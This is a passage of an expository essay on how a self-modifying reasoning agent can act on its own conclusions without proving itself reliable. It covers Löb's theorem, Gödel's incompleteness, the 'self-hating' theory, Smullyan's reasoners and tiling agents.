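# Acting on beliefs one does not trust: self-modifying agents and beliefs about one's own reliability

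## The question, and the parts of an agent it concerns

Epistemic self-doubt is doubt about one's own ability to reach true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* distinguishes it from other kinds of self-doubt, such as doubt about one's motives or driving skill. Philosophers study it as part of epistemology, the theory of knowledge and rational belief. Logicians face a version of it when they ask what a system of axioms can prove about itself. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies idealised reasoners mathematically, face it when they ask whether a program that can rewrite its own code would keep the code it reasons with.

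An agent is a person, a program or anything else that draws conclusions and acts on them. It can act only on its own beliefs, even if it has a low opinion of the process that produced them, or no opinion at all. When does such an agent act anyway, and when would it alter itself to stop acting on its own conclusions? Does it need a principle that connects what it believes to how reliable it thinks it is?

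### The deduction engine

*Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reduces the problem to a simple case. An agent that can modify itself lives in a fixed environment with no uncertainty. It has a full description of that environment, including itself, and every question it cares about is mathematical. It answers these questions with a deduction engine, a component that proves mathematical statements, and bases its decisions on what the engine proves. The engine uses energy that the agent wants for other purposes, so the agent considers replacing it with a pseudo-random statement evaluator. This is a routine that uses little energy and marks statements true or false by a fixed calculation whose results look like coin tosses. The question is why the agent should not make the swap.

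The question hardly arises for people. The post observes that people seem to think their beliefs are probably true, and someone who thinks this would not modify herself to stop acting on her beliefs. The agent might have a similar belief, that its engine is useful and does better than a random evaluator, but it gets its beliefs from the engine, so the engine would have to supply this one too. Mathematical logic makes that difficult. No consistent engine of reasonable strength can prove that it never proves a falsehood, and by Löb's theorem it can prove "if I prove this statement, it is true" only for statements that it proves anyway. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* asks why an agent that cannot formally believe that whatever it believes is true should even think its own continued existence is valuable.

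The belief has to be general because the decision is general. An agent that keeps its engine is relying on conclusions the engine has not yet reached, about problems the agent has not yet met. If it had already worked out everything the engine would ever prove, it could discard the engine without losing anything. Fallenstein and Soares make the same point on a larger scale. They argue that an agent that builds more intelligent versions of itself must reason about those versions in abstract terms, because it cannot predict their actions in detail.

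One reader of the post objected that even if observation can teach an agent something about certain mathematical statements, it does not follow that the real world is the same kind of thing as mathematics. The author replied that the simplified world was there to make the point clearer, and asked whether the problem would go away in a richer one. It probably would not, because an agent that is uncertain about its surroundings can be wrong about more things and still has to decide whether its own reasoning is worth the resources it uses.

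What belief would stop the swap? To answer this, we need to be more precise than the word "belief" allows, because an agent can have several beliefs about the same conclusion that sound alike but have different effects.

### Four parts of an agent

Suppose a ship's navigator has been awake for thirty hours. She reads the chart and concludes there are six metres of water over the sandbar at the harbour mouth. Her ship needs four, so she holds her course.

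Her first-order belief is about the world, in this case that there are six metres of water over the bar. She may also believe that she believes this, which is a belief about her own mind, not about the water. A belief about her reliability concerns how often conclusions like hers are true, for instance that in her present state she misreads one sounding in ten. Her action rule turns the conclusion into an act, for example "hold course if the chart gives at least a metre more than the ship draws".

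An agent can have each of these without the next. The navigator assumes that the figures on the chart are in metres, though on an old chart they might be in fathoms. Her whole calculation depends on this assumption, but she has never noticed making it and would not mention it if a colleague asked her to list the beliefs she was steering by. So she can have a first-order belief without believing that she has it. She is well aware of her belief about the six metres, since she has just written the figure in the log. But she may never have wondered how often the figures she writes there are right, in which case she has a belief about what she believes and none about her reliability.

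An agent's belief about its own reliability does not settle what it does or should do. A navigator may be sure that she reads charts correctly ninety-nine times in a hundred, but if the captain has relieved her, there is no rule by which her readings direct the ship. Even when she is on watch, how reliable she needs to be depends on the consequences of a mistake. Reading correctly nine times in ten may be enough for choosing where to anchor over soft mud, but far too little for crossing a bar of rock.

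The navigator's rule mentions only the depth of the water and the draught of the ship, so she can follow it without any opinion of herself. If the rule were "hold course if the chart gives a metre to spare and I am fit to read it", she would need such an opinion to hold course. Two agents with the same beliefs can therefore act differently if they follow different rules, and whether an agent "needs to trust itself" depends in part on which rule it follows.

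The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent needs a fairly good idea of what its beliefs are before it can usefully doubt that they are well formed. For example, a navigator who knows that one in ten of her figures is wrong cannot apply that error rate if she can't tell which figure she settled on.

A bridge principle is a rule that links first-order beliefs to beliefs about their reliability. "If I conclude it, it is true" is a very strong one. A milder example, which philosophers call Synchronic Reflection or Self-Respect, concerns degrees of belief:

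P(q | P(q) = x) = x

Here P(q) is the agent's present degree of belief in a statement q, and the upright bar means "given that". The principle requires that her degree of belief in q, given that she now believes q to degree x, be x. This does not follow from the axioms of probability alone, though it sounds empty. A navigator violates the principle if she finds that she is 95 per cent confident of the six metres but thinks that figure is too high for someone who has not slept.

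### Three kinds of distrust

The answer depends on whether the navigator's distrust of her own judgement means that she has no belief in her reliability, doubts it to some degree, or believes herself unreliable.

A navigator with no belief about her reliability has never considered the matter, so nothing she believes about herself conflicts with what she believes about the water. Whether she acts depends only on her action rule. If the rule requires a belief about reliability, she cannot act; otherwise, she sails on.

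A navigator who doubts herself to some degree has to decide how far to lower her confidence and whether what is left is enough to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a case of this kind from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor has just settled on a diagnosis of embolism when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. If she is rational, she feels some pressure to lower her confidence, and to check her work again or ask a colleague. The news concerns only the doctor, so it is not obvious what rule should determine its effect on her confidence in a diagnosis of the patient. Such news also should not always change what a person believes. Someone who hears from a smirking practical joker that he has swallowed a hallucinogenic drug may reasonably carry on believing what he sees.

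Believing oneself unreliable is more drastic. Suppose the navigator only has to judge whether the bar is deep enough, and believes that four out of five of her "yes" verdicts in this state are wrong. Then her "yes" is evidence for "no". She cannot accept this and still believe that the bar is deep enough, so she must give up either the verdict or her belief that such verdicts are usually wrong. If she believed that only one in ten were wrong, she could keep both that belief and the verdict, with somewhat less confidence in the verdict.

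But the threshold depends on the question. If she must pick the exact depth from twenty possible figures and is right four times in ten, she is wrong more often than not, but does eight times as well as random guessing. "Unreliable" therefore means little without a comparison, and for the agent with the deduction engine the comparison is with the pseudo-random evaluator.

Distrust also varies in scope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates was confident that he did not know what virtue was, so he endorsed no particular answer, but he still trusted the tools he used to look for one. Descartes questioned the reliability of a whole faculty, sense perception, and so put every belief that came from it under suspicion. A question about the deduction engine is similarly broad, because it concerns everything the agent will ever conclude.

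The agent is still in a different position from Descartes, who had found reasons to doubt his senses. The agent has found no reason to doubt its engine and only lacks a general proof that the engine is right. Another reader of *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* pointed out that the engine also cannot prove that it proves false statements. (This holds if the engine is in fact free of error, because such a proof would itself be an error.) The engine can, however, prove that the pseudo-random evaluator accepts false statements, by running the calculation until the evaluator marks as true something the engine can refute. The reader concluded that the evaluator must be at least as bad as the engine. The post's author agreed, but replied that correct deduction takes energy, and that an agent whose deductions are not helping it would do better to save that energy.

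The reply shows that a lack of evidence against the engine is no reason to spend resources on it, but not that the agent should swap. An agent with no belief about its reliability has not accepted that its deductions are useless. Accepting that would mean believing it is unreliable, which is a different kind of distrust, and the agent has no grounds for it. The post later discusses degrees of doubt, using the example of an agent that is 99 per cent confident of its own correctness.

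### Formal systems and notation

Researchers study agents that act on proofs because proof makes the differences between levels of belief exact. Whether such an agent believes a statement, believes that it believes the statement, and believes that its belief is correct are separate questions about what follows from its axioms. Studying these agents doesn't imply that people or working machines reason this way.

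A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and a set of rules for deriving sentences from other sentences, all explicit enough for a machine to check. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and it proves the last sentence on the list. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, a system of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Writing S(x) for the number after x, two of its axioms are

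x + 0 = x
x + S(y) = S(x + y)

The number 1 is S(0), and 2 is S(S(0)). The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 starts from S(0) + S(0). This equals S(S(0) + 0) by the second axiom, and S(0) + 0 is S(0) by the first. The sum is therefore S(S(0)), which is 2.

For any sentence φ, □φ means "there is a proof of φ in the system that the agent reasons with", or "the agent proves φ" for short. If φ is 1 + 1 = 2, then φ is about numbers and □φ is about proofs, and the derivation just given makes □φ true. Kurt Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so □φ is itself a sentence of arithmetic, which the system may or may not prove. Logicians write T ⊢ φ to state, from outside a system T, that T proves φ. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents*, a guide to a paper on agents that build other agents, reads T ⊢ □φ as "T knows that there is a T-proof of φ".

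An agent that reasons with T believes φ if T ⊢ φ, believes that it believes φ if T ⊢ □φ, and believes itself reliable about φ if T ⊢ □φ → φ, where the arrow means "if … then". In Peano Arithmetic, the first belief brings the second with it, because a system that has a proof can also verify that it is one. The first also brings the third, because a proven sentence follows from any assumption. The third belief would be useful for a sentence the agent has not settled, but the agent cannot count on having it there. Work on such agents often uses "trust" in a correspondingly narrow sense. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, which discusses a paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, explains it as formally proving that the conclusions of another agent's reasoning will be true.

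A system is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction. The symbol ⊥ stands for a plainly refutable sentence; the course notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* use the denial of 0 = 0. The system's consistency is then expressed by the sentence ¬□⊥, "this system does not prove ⊥". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that no consistent system with a checkable set of axioms and enough arithmetic can prove this sentence about itself.

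Every sound system is consistent, because no contradiction is true, but a consistent system can be unsound. One example consists of the basic axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, without the principle of induction, plus the sentence "some number is its own successor". This system is consistent because all its axioms hold in a structure made up of the whole numbers and one extra point at infinity, whose successor is itself. It is unsound because the added sentence is false of the whole numbers.

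An agent cannot assert its own soundness in arithmetic with the single sentence "everything I prove is true", because arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own sentences. Logicians instead use the soundness schema, the collection of all sentences of the form □φ → φ, one for each φ. Consistency is the case where φ is ⊥, since "if I prove ⊥, then ⊥" is equivalent to "I do not prove ⊥".

The action rule is not part of this notation. *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, another forum post, describes a hypothetical program called Lucy that goes through its possible actions and looks for a formal proof that one of them will increase expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. These actions include rewriting its own code. The signs □ and ⊢ describe what Lucy can prove. Lucy's program makes it act when it finds a proof, whether or not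 it can prove anything about its own soundness.

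## How an agent acts on a conclusion without believing itself reliable

Lucy needs only a proof and a rule that turns the proof into an act. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), wrote down a very simple rule of this kind in order to study agents that build agents like themselves. Their agent has a goal G, which any outcome either meets or misses, and a list of acts it can perform. It performs an act b only if it has proved

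b → G

or in words, "if I do b, I reach the goal". If it finds no such proof for any act, it does nothing.

### The two registers

Suppose the agent has to set two registers, memory cells that each hold a whole number from 0 to 9, so that the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. The agent can choose from a hundred acts, one for each pair of numbers, and it has a description of what each act does: writing m and n leaves m in the first register and n in the second.

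The agent goes through the pairs looking for a proof. With 3 and 5 the sum is right but the product is 15. With 3 and 4 the product is right but the sum is 7. With 2 and 6 it finds this:

1. If the agent writes 2 and 6, the first register holds 2 and the second holds 6. (From the description of the registers.)
2. 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. (By arithmetic.)
3. If the agent writes 2 and 6, the registers hold numbers with sum 8 and product 12. (From lines 1 and 2.)

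Line 3 has the form b → G, so the agent writes 2 and 6. Every line is about registers or numbers, not the agent's proofs or how often they are right. The agent's code makes it write the pair when a line of this form turns up, so the step from line 3 to the act isn't an inference and needs no premise.

The agent succeeds only if its reasoning is in fact reliable. If the second register is faulty and turns every 6 into a 7, line 1 is false and the agent misses its goal. Believing that its proofs are correct would not fix the register, and the agent can still write without that belief.

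Would the agent be safer if the rule did demand a premise about reliability? Suppose the agent also had to prove that it is reliable about the sentence in question:

□(b → G) → (b → G)

This requirement would never stop the agent from acting, because the longer sentence follows immediately from b → G. If the agent instead had to prove the whole soundness schema, it would never act if its system is consistent, because the schema includes the system's own consistency, which the system can't prove.

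Lewis Carroll made a related point about people in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds another premise, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise then asks for yet another premise, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner has to be disposed to draw conclusions from the premises it has, just as a proof-based agent has to be disposed to act on its conclusions.

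Yudkowsky and Herreshoff observe that such an agent believes every proof anyone shows it, but does not accept the general claim that it should. If someone hands it a thousand-line proof, it checks each line against its own axioms and rules, and by the end it has proved the last line itself. This works for any sentence. But the general claim also covers proofs that nobody has shown it yet, and the agent can't check those.

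A cashier who checks every banknote under a lamp is in a similar position. She accepts each note that passes, but she might refuse to sign a statement that no forgery could ever pass. Her refusal doesn't stop her from serving customers, but it would matter if she had to approve in advance the notes that a colleague will check tomorrow. Similarly, the agent's missing belief matters when it has to approve another agent's future proofs.

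### An agent that proves its own inconsistency

The register agent may tacitly trust itself, and real distrust might make it stop acting. We can test this by giving an agent the worst possible opinion of its own reasoning and seeing whether it still acts.

Let T be Peano Arithmetic plus one more axiom, "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, calls T the "self-hating theory". If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which hardly any mathematician doubts, the new axiom is false, but T is still consistent. If adding the axiom led to a contradiction, Peano Arithmetic could refute the axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

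T also proves that T itself is inconsistent. Any proof in Peano Arithmetic is also a proof in T, and T is strong enough to establish this, so if Peano Arithmetic proves a contradiction, T does too. Writing □ for provability in T, we have T ⊢ □⊥. It follows that T proves □φ for every sentence φ. The derivation uses two of the standard conditions on provability that *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets out:

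1. T ⊢ ⊥ → φ, because anything follows from a contradiction.
2. T ⊢ □(⊥ → φ), because a system that proves a sentence can also prove that it does.
3. T ⊢ □⊥ → □φ, because a proof of ⊥ → φ and a proof of ⊥ join into a proof of φ.
4. T ⊢ □⊥, as just shown.
5. T ⊢ □φ, from lines 3 and 4.

An agent that reasons with T therefore believes that it believes everything. For any sentence, it proves that it can prove both the sentence and its denial, one of which must be false, so by its own account its conclusions are no better than those of the pseudo-random evaluator. T proves □⊥ and also refutes ⊥, so it proves that its own soundness schema, □φ → φ, has a false case, whereas a system that merely fails to prove the schema leaves its reliability open.

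Now give this agent the two registers. The proof about 2 and 6 uses only the description of the registers and ordinary arithmetic, so the agent finds it and writes 2 and 6. The agent also proves "there is a proof that writing 3 and 5 reaches the goal", but its rule does not respond to that sentence. The rule requires a proof of "if I write 3 and 5, I reach the goal", and no such proof exists, because 3 × 5 is 15 and T is consistent. (This assumes that the agent cannot prove in advance that it won't write 3 and 5. Logicians count "if b, then G" as true whenever b is false, so such a proof would give it the conditional for free.)

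Suppose the designer had instead written the rule "do b once you have proved that b → G is provable". An agent using Peano Arithmetic would act the same under either rule. Peano Arithmetic is sound, so whenever it proves that a proof exists, one does. But an agent using T could now write any of the hundred pairs, since it proves that every one of them provably reaches the goal. The original rule keeps the agent selective because it requires the proof itself, not just the belief that one exists.

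The false axiom can still lose the agent money. Suppose a bookmaker sets up a machine that prints every proof in Peano Arithmetic, one after another, and offers the agent a contract. The agent pays ten coins now and collects a hundred if the machine ever prints a proof of a contradiction. If the agent's goal is to collect the hundred coins eventually, it can reason like this: there is a proof of a contradiction, the machine eventually prints every proof, and so if I buy the contract, I collect. The agent now has a proof of the form b → G, so it buys the contract. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, the machine never prints a proof of a contradiction and the agent never collects.

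The agent won't change its mind however long it watches the machine. Aaronson imagines asking which number codes the proof of a contradiction. It must be larger than 10^500,000, since otherwise one could check all the smaller numbers and find that none of them works. T proves that some number codes a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic, but it also proves of each particular number that it does not. So the agent expects to see a million printouts without a contradiction. For the same reason, it would turn the contract down if the bookmaker added a deadline, however distant, because it could work out that the machine prints no contradiction by then.

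The damage is therefore limited. If T proves that a machine stops within a million steps, it does, because otherwise Peano Arithmetic could prove that it doesn't by tracing those steps, and T would contradict itself. If T proves that a machine never stops, that is also true, because if the machine did stop, Peano Arithmetic could prove it, and T would again contradict itself. The simplest false statements that T proves are claims that something will happen eventually, with no limit on when. An agent using T can therefore set registers perfectly well and still be easily exploited by the bookmaker.

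This agent would do worse if it also believed itself consistent. *The consistency of inconsistency claims* (Oxford University Press, 2016) proves that adding the true statement "T is consistent" to a theory like T produces a contradiction, since T already proves the opposite. A contradictory theory proves b → G for every act b, so the agent would have a proof for each of the hundred pairs and would write whichever pair it reached first.

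The post suggests that when we think a theory is consistent but are unsure whether it is true, adding the claim that it is inconsistent might sometimes be safer than adding the claim that it is consistent. But this protects only against contradiction. The agent that believes itself inconsistent avoids acting at random but still loses its ten coins.

### Whether acting on a conclusion is believing it

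The agent using T writes 2 and 6 while proving that its own proofs are worthless. By the definition used so far, it believes that 2 and 6 will reach the goal, because it has proved that they will. But that definition belongs to the formal model, and someone could object that real belief in a conclusion includes some confidence in how one reached it. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* comes close to this view, claiming that an agent needs to believe in its own soundness before it can apply its reasoning with confidence. The register agent has no such belief among its theorems, so the claim holds for it only if "belief" also covers what an agent never states but shows in how it works.

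In the comments on the post, one reader proposed a separate word for these, "alief". The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler introduced the term in *Alief and Belief* (2008) for an automatic, habitual response that can guide behaviour against a person's considered opinion. One of her examples is a visitor to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon who is sure that the glass will hold but trembles when she steps onto it, because she has an alief that she is in danger.

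The reader adapted the term to agents that reason by logic. Such an agent's aliefs are the axioms and theorems that inform its actions, and its beliefs are those it explicitly endorses. The post had mentioned a chess-playing robot whose program contains rules of chess but no assumption that they are the correct rules. In the reader's terms, the rules are aliefs that the robot doesn't endorse. Similarly, an agent that reasons with a system L acts on its proofs in L, though it can't endorse L as a whole.

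This describes the agent using T quite well. Its endorsed opinion is that it proves falsehoods, but it acts on its proofs anyway, because nothing in the agent requires its actions to match that opinion. The word "alief" is misleading in one respect, though, because Gendler's aliefs are associations that persist whatever the evidence, like the visitor's fear of the drop. The register agent's conclusions follow from its description of the registers and would change if a technician corrected it.

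The discussion also shows how hard it is to say what an agent tacitly holds. The post's author took the aliefs to include an extra assumption, that the agent's proofs are true of its surroundings. On that reading, the register agent does trust itself, but tacitly. The reader objected that the author had also said this assumption leaves the agent's reasoning unchanged, and asked what the assumption was supposed to do. The objection seems right for the register agent. Its code is the same whether or not we credit it with the assumption, so the assumption can't explain why it acts.

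Some philosophers hold that an agent can act on a conclusion it does not believe. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen treats belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which a person can't simply choose to have. Accepting something means adopting a policy of using it as a premise, which a person can do at will. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while believing him guilty.

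Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), adds that people accept things in one setting and not in another. Someone planning a building may take for granted that the cost will be at the top of the estimates, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. If a friend offered him a bet on the actual cost, he would not take that figure for granted.

On this view, "acts but distrusts" is an ordinary condition. The sleepless navigator can accept that there are six metres of water over the bar, because she has to steer by some figure, and still doubt it. But she needs a reason to accept this figure rather than another. The lawyer's reason for accepting that her client is innocent doesn't depend on whether he is, since the court needs someone to argue his side either way. The navigator, however, could run aground if the depth is wrong, so she has reason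 to steer by the figure only if she thinks it is a better guide than the alternatives, or at least that it errs on the safe side. She therefore needs some view of how good the figure is, even if she doesn't believe it.

The register agent does not fit this account, because it never decides which of its conclusions to use. Its rule applies to every proof of the right form, in every setting. If anyone accepted the agent's proofs as premises for action, it was the designer who wrote the rule. The designer may have had good reasons to rely on the proofs, but the agent need not contain those reasons.

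Frank Ramsey's account ties belief most closely to action. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, he proposed that the strength of a person's belief is roughly how far she is prepared to act on it. She need not have any thoughts about the belief itself. In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), he considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant meals. He was willing to say that the chicken believes such caterpillars are poisonous, though it presumably has no views about its own reliability.

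Ramsey also showed how doubt can appear in what a person does. A traveller at a crossroads thinks that one of the two roads is probably right. She sets off along it, but there is a man in a field some way off who knows the way. Does she cross the field to ask him? Let r be the value to her of reaching the right place, w the value of ending up in the wrong one, and p her degree of belief that she is on the right road. Without asking, she can expect pr + (1 − p)w. If she asks, she gets r, less the cost c of the detour. The two are equal when

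p = 1 − c / (r − w)

If the right village is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing, and she would give up at most 1 to ask the way, her degree of belief is 0.9. She acts on her opinion while distrusting it a little, and the longest detour she would make to ask measures how much she distrusts it.

If Ramsey is right, a person can't disbelieve a conclusion while acting on it without reservation. Bratman's builder is consistent with this, even though he budgets for a cost he doesn't expect. You can't tell what someone believes from a single act, because the act also depends on what he wants and fears. The bets the builder would refuse show that he gives the highest cost only a modest chance, but a modest chance of disaster is enough to make him plan for it.

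The agent using T is prepared to write 2 and 6, so on Ramsey's account it believes that doing so reaches the goal. It would also buy the bookmaker's contract, so it believes that arithmetic is inconsistent, and it would buy that contract too if the machine printed proofs in T instead. These two beliefs are about different things and lead to different acts. The agent's low opinion of its proofs doesn't weaken its belief about the registers in the way the traveller's doubt weakens her belief about the road, because its rule doesn't use that opinion. Once it had found its proof, it would have no use for even a free check of its arithmetic.

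## What happens when an agent is given general trust in itself

The register agent acts well without believing itself reliable, but none of its beliefs give it a reason not to replace its reasoning with something that uses fewer resources. An obvious repair is to add the bridge principle "whatever I prove is true" to its axioms. Formally, this is the soundness schema, □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Here "I" has to include the agent after the change, so □ refers to proofs that may use the new axioms.

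An agent with this principle proves every sentence, including the sentence that writing 3 and 5 reaches the goal, although 3 × 5 is 15. By Löb's theorem, a system that contains basic arithmetic and proves □φ → φ also proves φ, and the principle gives the agent □φ → φ for every sentence φ.

### Löb's proof

The proof works for any system T that meets four conditions.

- Self-reference: for every sentence φ there is a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The double arrow means "if and only if", so ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ".
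- Closure under inference: T proves whatever follows logically from what it proves, and it proves this about itself, in the form □(α → β) → (□α → □β).
- Proving that one proves what one proves: whenever T proves α, it also proves □α.
- Believing that one believes what one believes: T proves □α → □□α for every α, including those it has not settled.

Gödel's number codes allow a sentence to refer to itself. For example, the formula "if filling the blank in formula number __ with that formula's own number gives a provable sentence, then φ" has a blank and a number of its own, say 5,000. Filling the blank with 5,000 produces a sentence about the result of filling the blank in formula 5,000 with 5,000, which is that same sentence.

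Let φ be "if I write 3 and 5, I reach the goal", and let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". An agent that trusts itself about φ can reason, "Suppose ψ is provable. Then I can prove both ψ and that ψ is provable, and from these I can prove φ. I trust my proofs of φ, so φ is true. I have now shown that if ψ is provable, then φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so I have proved ψ. Therefore ψ is provable, and φ follows."

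In symbols:

1. □φ → φ. (The agent's trust in itself about φ.)
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). (By self-reference.)
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). (The agent has proved half of line 2, so it proves that it proves it.)
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). (From line 3, by closure.)
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). (From line 4, by closure again.)
6. □ψ → □□ψ. (The agent believes that it believes what it believes.)
7. □ψ → □φ. (From lines 5 and 6.)
8. □ψ → φ. (From lines 7 and 1.)
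9. ψ. (From lines 8 and 2.)
10. □ψ. (The agent has proved ψ, so it proves that it proves it.)
11. φ. (From lines 8 and 10.)

The agent proves φ without multiplying 3 by 5. The same proof works for any sentence in place of φ, so an agent that trusts itself about every sentence proves every sentence.

Lines 3, 6 and 10 rely on the agent's belief that it believes something, and the derivation fails if any of them is missing. But believing that one believes is harmless by itself. Peano Arithmetic can prove everything about its own proofs that the derivation requires, and without line 1 the derivation gets only as far as line 7, which is true. The agent's belief in its own reliability enters once, between lines 7 and 8, where the agent goes from "I would prove φ" to "φ". The proof shows that a consistent agent cannot hold this belief about any φ it has not proved.

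Löb published the theorem in 1955 to answer a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence h that is equivalent to its own provability, meaning that T proves h ↔ □h. By Löb's theorem it does, because T proves □h → h, which is half of the equivalence. The equivalence alone seems to allow h to be either true and provable or false and unprovable.

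Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is the contradiction ⊥. An agent that trusts itself about ⊥ believes that it is consistent, ¬□⊥. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves ¬□⊥ also proves ⊥, so no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. In this case, ψ is Gödel's sentence, "this sentence is not provable".

The agent can follow this argument about itself. The online mathematics reference nLab's *Löb's theorem* gives the theorem as a single formula, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which T itself proves. With ⊥ for φ it becomes

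□¬□⊥ → □⊥

or, turned round, "if I am consistent, I cannot prove that I am". So the agent knows about its limitation and can't use the knowledge to get past it.

### Reasoners who believe in themselves

The argument applies to beliefs as well as proofs. The logician Raymond Smullyan drew the parallel in *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986) and developed it in a book of puzzles, *Forever Undecided* (1987). He writes Bp for "the reasoner believes p, now or at some later time".

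Smullyan's main character, a "reasoner of type 4", believes all the truths of propositional logic and whatever follows from his beliefs, and he knows this about himself. When he believes something, he believes that he believes it, and he knows this about himself too. These are the conditions for Löb's theorem, except for self-reference. Smullyan gets self-reference from an island where every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A native tells the reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If the reasoner accepts the rules of the island, he believes that the native is a knight if and only if he himself will never believe that the native is a knight.

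Suppose the reasoner also believes that he is consistent. He thinks, "If I ever believed this man was a knight, I would believe what he told me, which is that I don't believe it. I would also be aware that I did believe it, so I would be inconsistent. I am never inconsistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight. That is what he said, so he is a knight."

The reasoner now believes that the native is a knight and notices that he believes it. The native said he would never believe this, so the reasoner concludes that the native is a knave. His beliefs are now inconsistent because he assumed that they could not become so.

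A reasoner who trusts himself even more needs less self-knowledge to get into trouble. Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if, for every p, he believes that if he believes p, then p is true. This is the soundness schema applied to the reasoner's own beliefs. Suppose a conceited reasoner uses ordinary logic, has no awareness of his own beliefs, and meets the same native. He reasons that if the native is a knave, the native's statement is false, so he will believe the native is a knight. Since he thinks he is never wrong, the native would then be a knight, which is impossible for a knave. He concludes that the native is a knight and, because the native's statement must therefore be true, that he does not believe the native is a knight.

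This reasoner believes something and also falsely believes that he doesn't believe it. Smullyan calls him peculiar. His beliefs aren't yet contradictory, since he might never notice what he believes about the native, but they become contradictory if he does. This doesn't require him to believe that he always notices his beliefs, so the contradiction doesn't depend on line 6 of Löb's proof.

A modest reasoner, in Smullyan's sense, believes "if I believe p, then p is true" only for those p that he believes. In these terms, Löb's theorem is that every reasoner of type 4 is modest if he has a suitable self-referential belief for each p. The name is slightly misleading, because a modest reasoner may be completely certain of everything he believes and only declines to vouch for beliefs he does not yet have. A conceited reasoner who meets the conditions of the theorem also counts as modest, but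 only because he ends up believing everything.

Even justified trust in a single belief can have strange results. In another of Smullyan's puzzles, a reasoner with rheumatism wants to try the island's sulphur baths. His doctor tells him that the cure is largely psychological, and that it will work if he believes it will. The reasoner trusts his doctor but doesn't know whether he will ever believe in the cure. Then a native says, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then the cure will work." With this remark as ψ and "the cure will work" as φ, the reasoner can follow Löb's proof and become convinced that the cure will work, without learning anything about sulphur. If the doctor was right, it does work, but the reasoner is just as convinced if the doctor was wrong.

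A person who hears such a remark can avoid these traps by following Smullyan's advice to stop believing the rules of the island. This remedy is not available in Peano Arithmetic, because the counterpart of the native's remark is a theorem there.

### Trusting a system from outside

General self-trust is fatal because the agent's trust covers proofs that use that same trust. The designer can avoid this by making the new axioms refer only to the old system. Let L be the system the agent starts with, and write □<sub>L</sub> for provability in L. Let L′ be L together with the axiom

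□<sub>L</sub>φ → φ

for every sentence φ. If L is sound, all these axioms are true, so L′ is sound as well. L′ also proves that L is consistent, which L can't do if it is consistent.

Löb's proof does not make L′ inconsistent, because it fails at line 10 when we repeat it inside L′ with □<sub>L</sub> in place of □. Everything works up to line 9, where L′ proves ψ. Line 10 would then have to be "L proves ψ", but the derivation of ψ used one of the new axioms, which L does not have. If φ is ⊥, for example, ψ amounts to "L does not prove this sentence", which is true and provable in L′ but not in L.

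In *Languages with Self Reference II* (1988), the computer scientist Donald Perlis distinguishes between reading a theory of an agent's beliefs as the agent's own reasoning and reading it as the reasoning of someone else who is studying the agent. An observer can reasonably believe that whatever the agent proves is true, and L′ is such an observer of L.

The observer can be wrong about whether L is sound. If L is the self-hating theory, which proves its own inconsistency, then L′ contradicts itself. The axioms that turn L into L′ are only as well justified as the designer's belief that L is sound, and the grounds for that belief have to come from outside L.

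An agent that reasons with L′ also has no general trust in L′, because Löb's theorem applies to L′ as it did to L. The agent can approve a component or successor that reasons with L but not, on these grounds, one that reasons with L′. The designer could move on to L″, which trusts L′, and then to a system that trusts L″. *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* follows a series of this kind, using rules that let the agent infer s from "a proof of s exists". Each enlarged system produces new proofs that need another rule, and the problem remains after infinitely many rules.

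Even infinitely many steps are not enough. Suppose an agent uses a system that combines L, L′, L″ and all the later ones. Any proof in it uses finitely many axioms, so the proof already belongs to one of the systems in the series, and the next system includes an axiom of trust in that one. Each of the agent's proofs is therefore covered by some axiom of trust. But the agent can't use these axioms to prove that all its proofs are covered, because that would be trust in the combined system, which Löb's theorem rules out.

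A rule that lets an agent conclude φ after proving □φ is weaker than the axiom □φ → φ, because the agent can use the axiom, but not the rule, under a supposition. At line 8 of Löb's proof, for example, the agent has shown only that □φ would hold if ψ were provable, so the rule does not apply. *Forever Undecided* calls a reasoner stable if he believes p whenever he believes that he believes p. Peano Arithmetic is stable if it is sound, so adding the rule gives it no new theorems.

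### Giving up introspection

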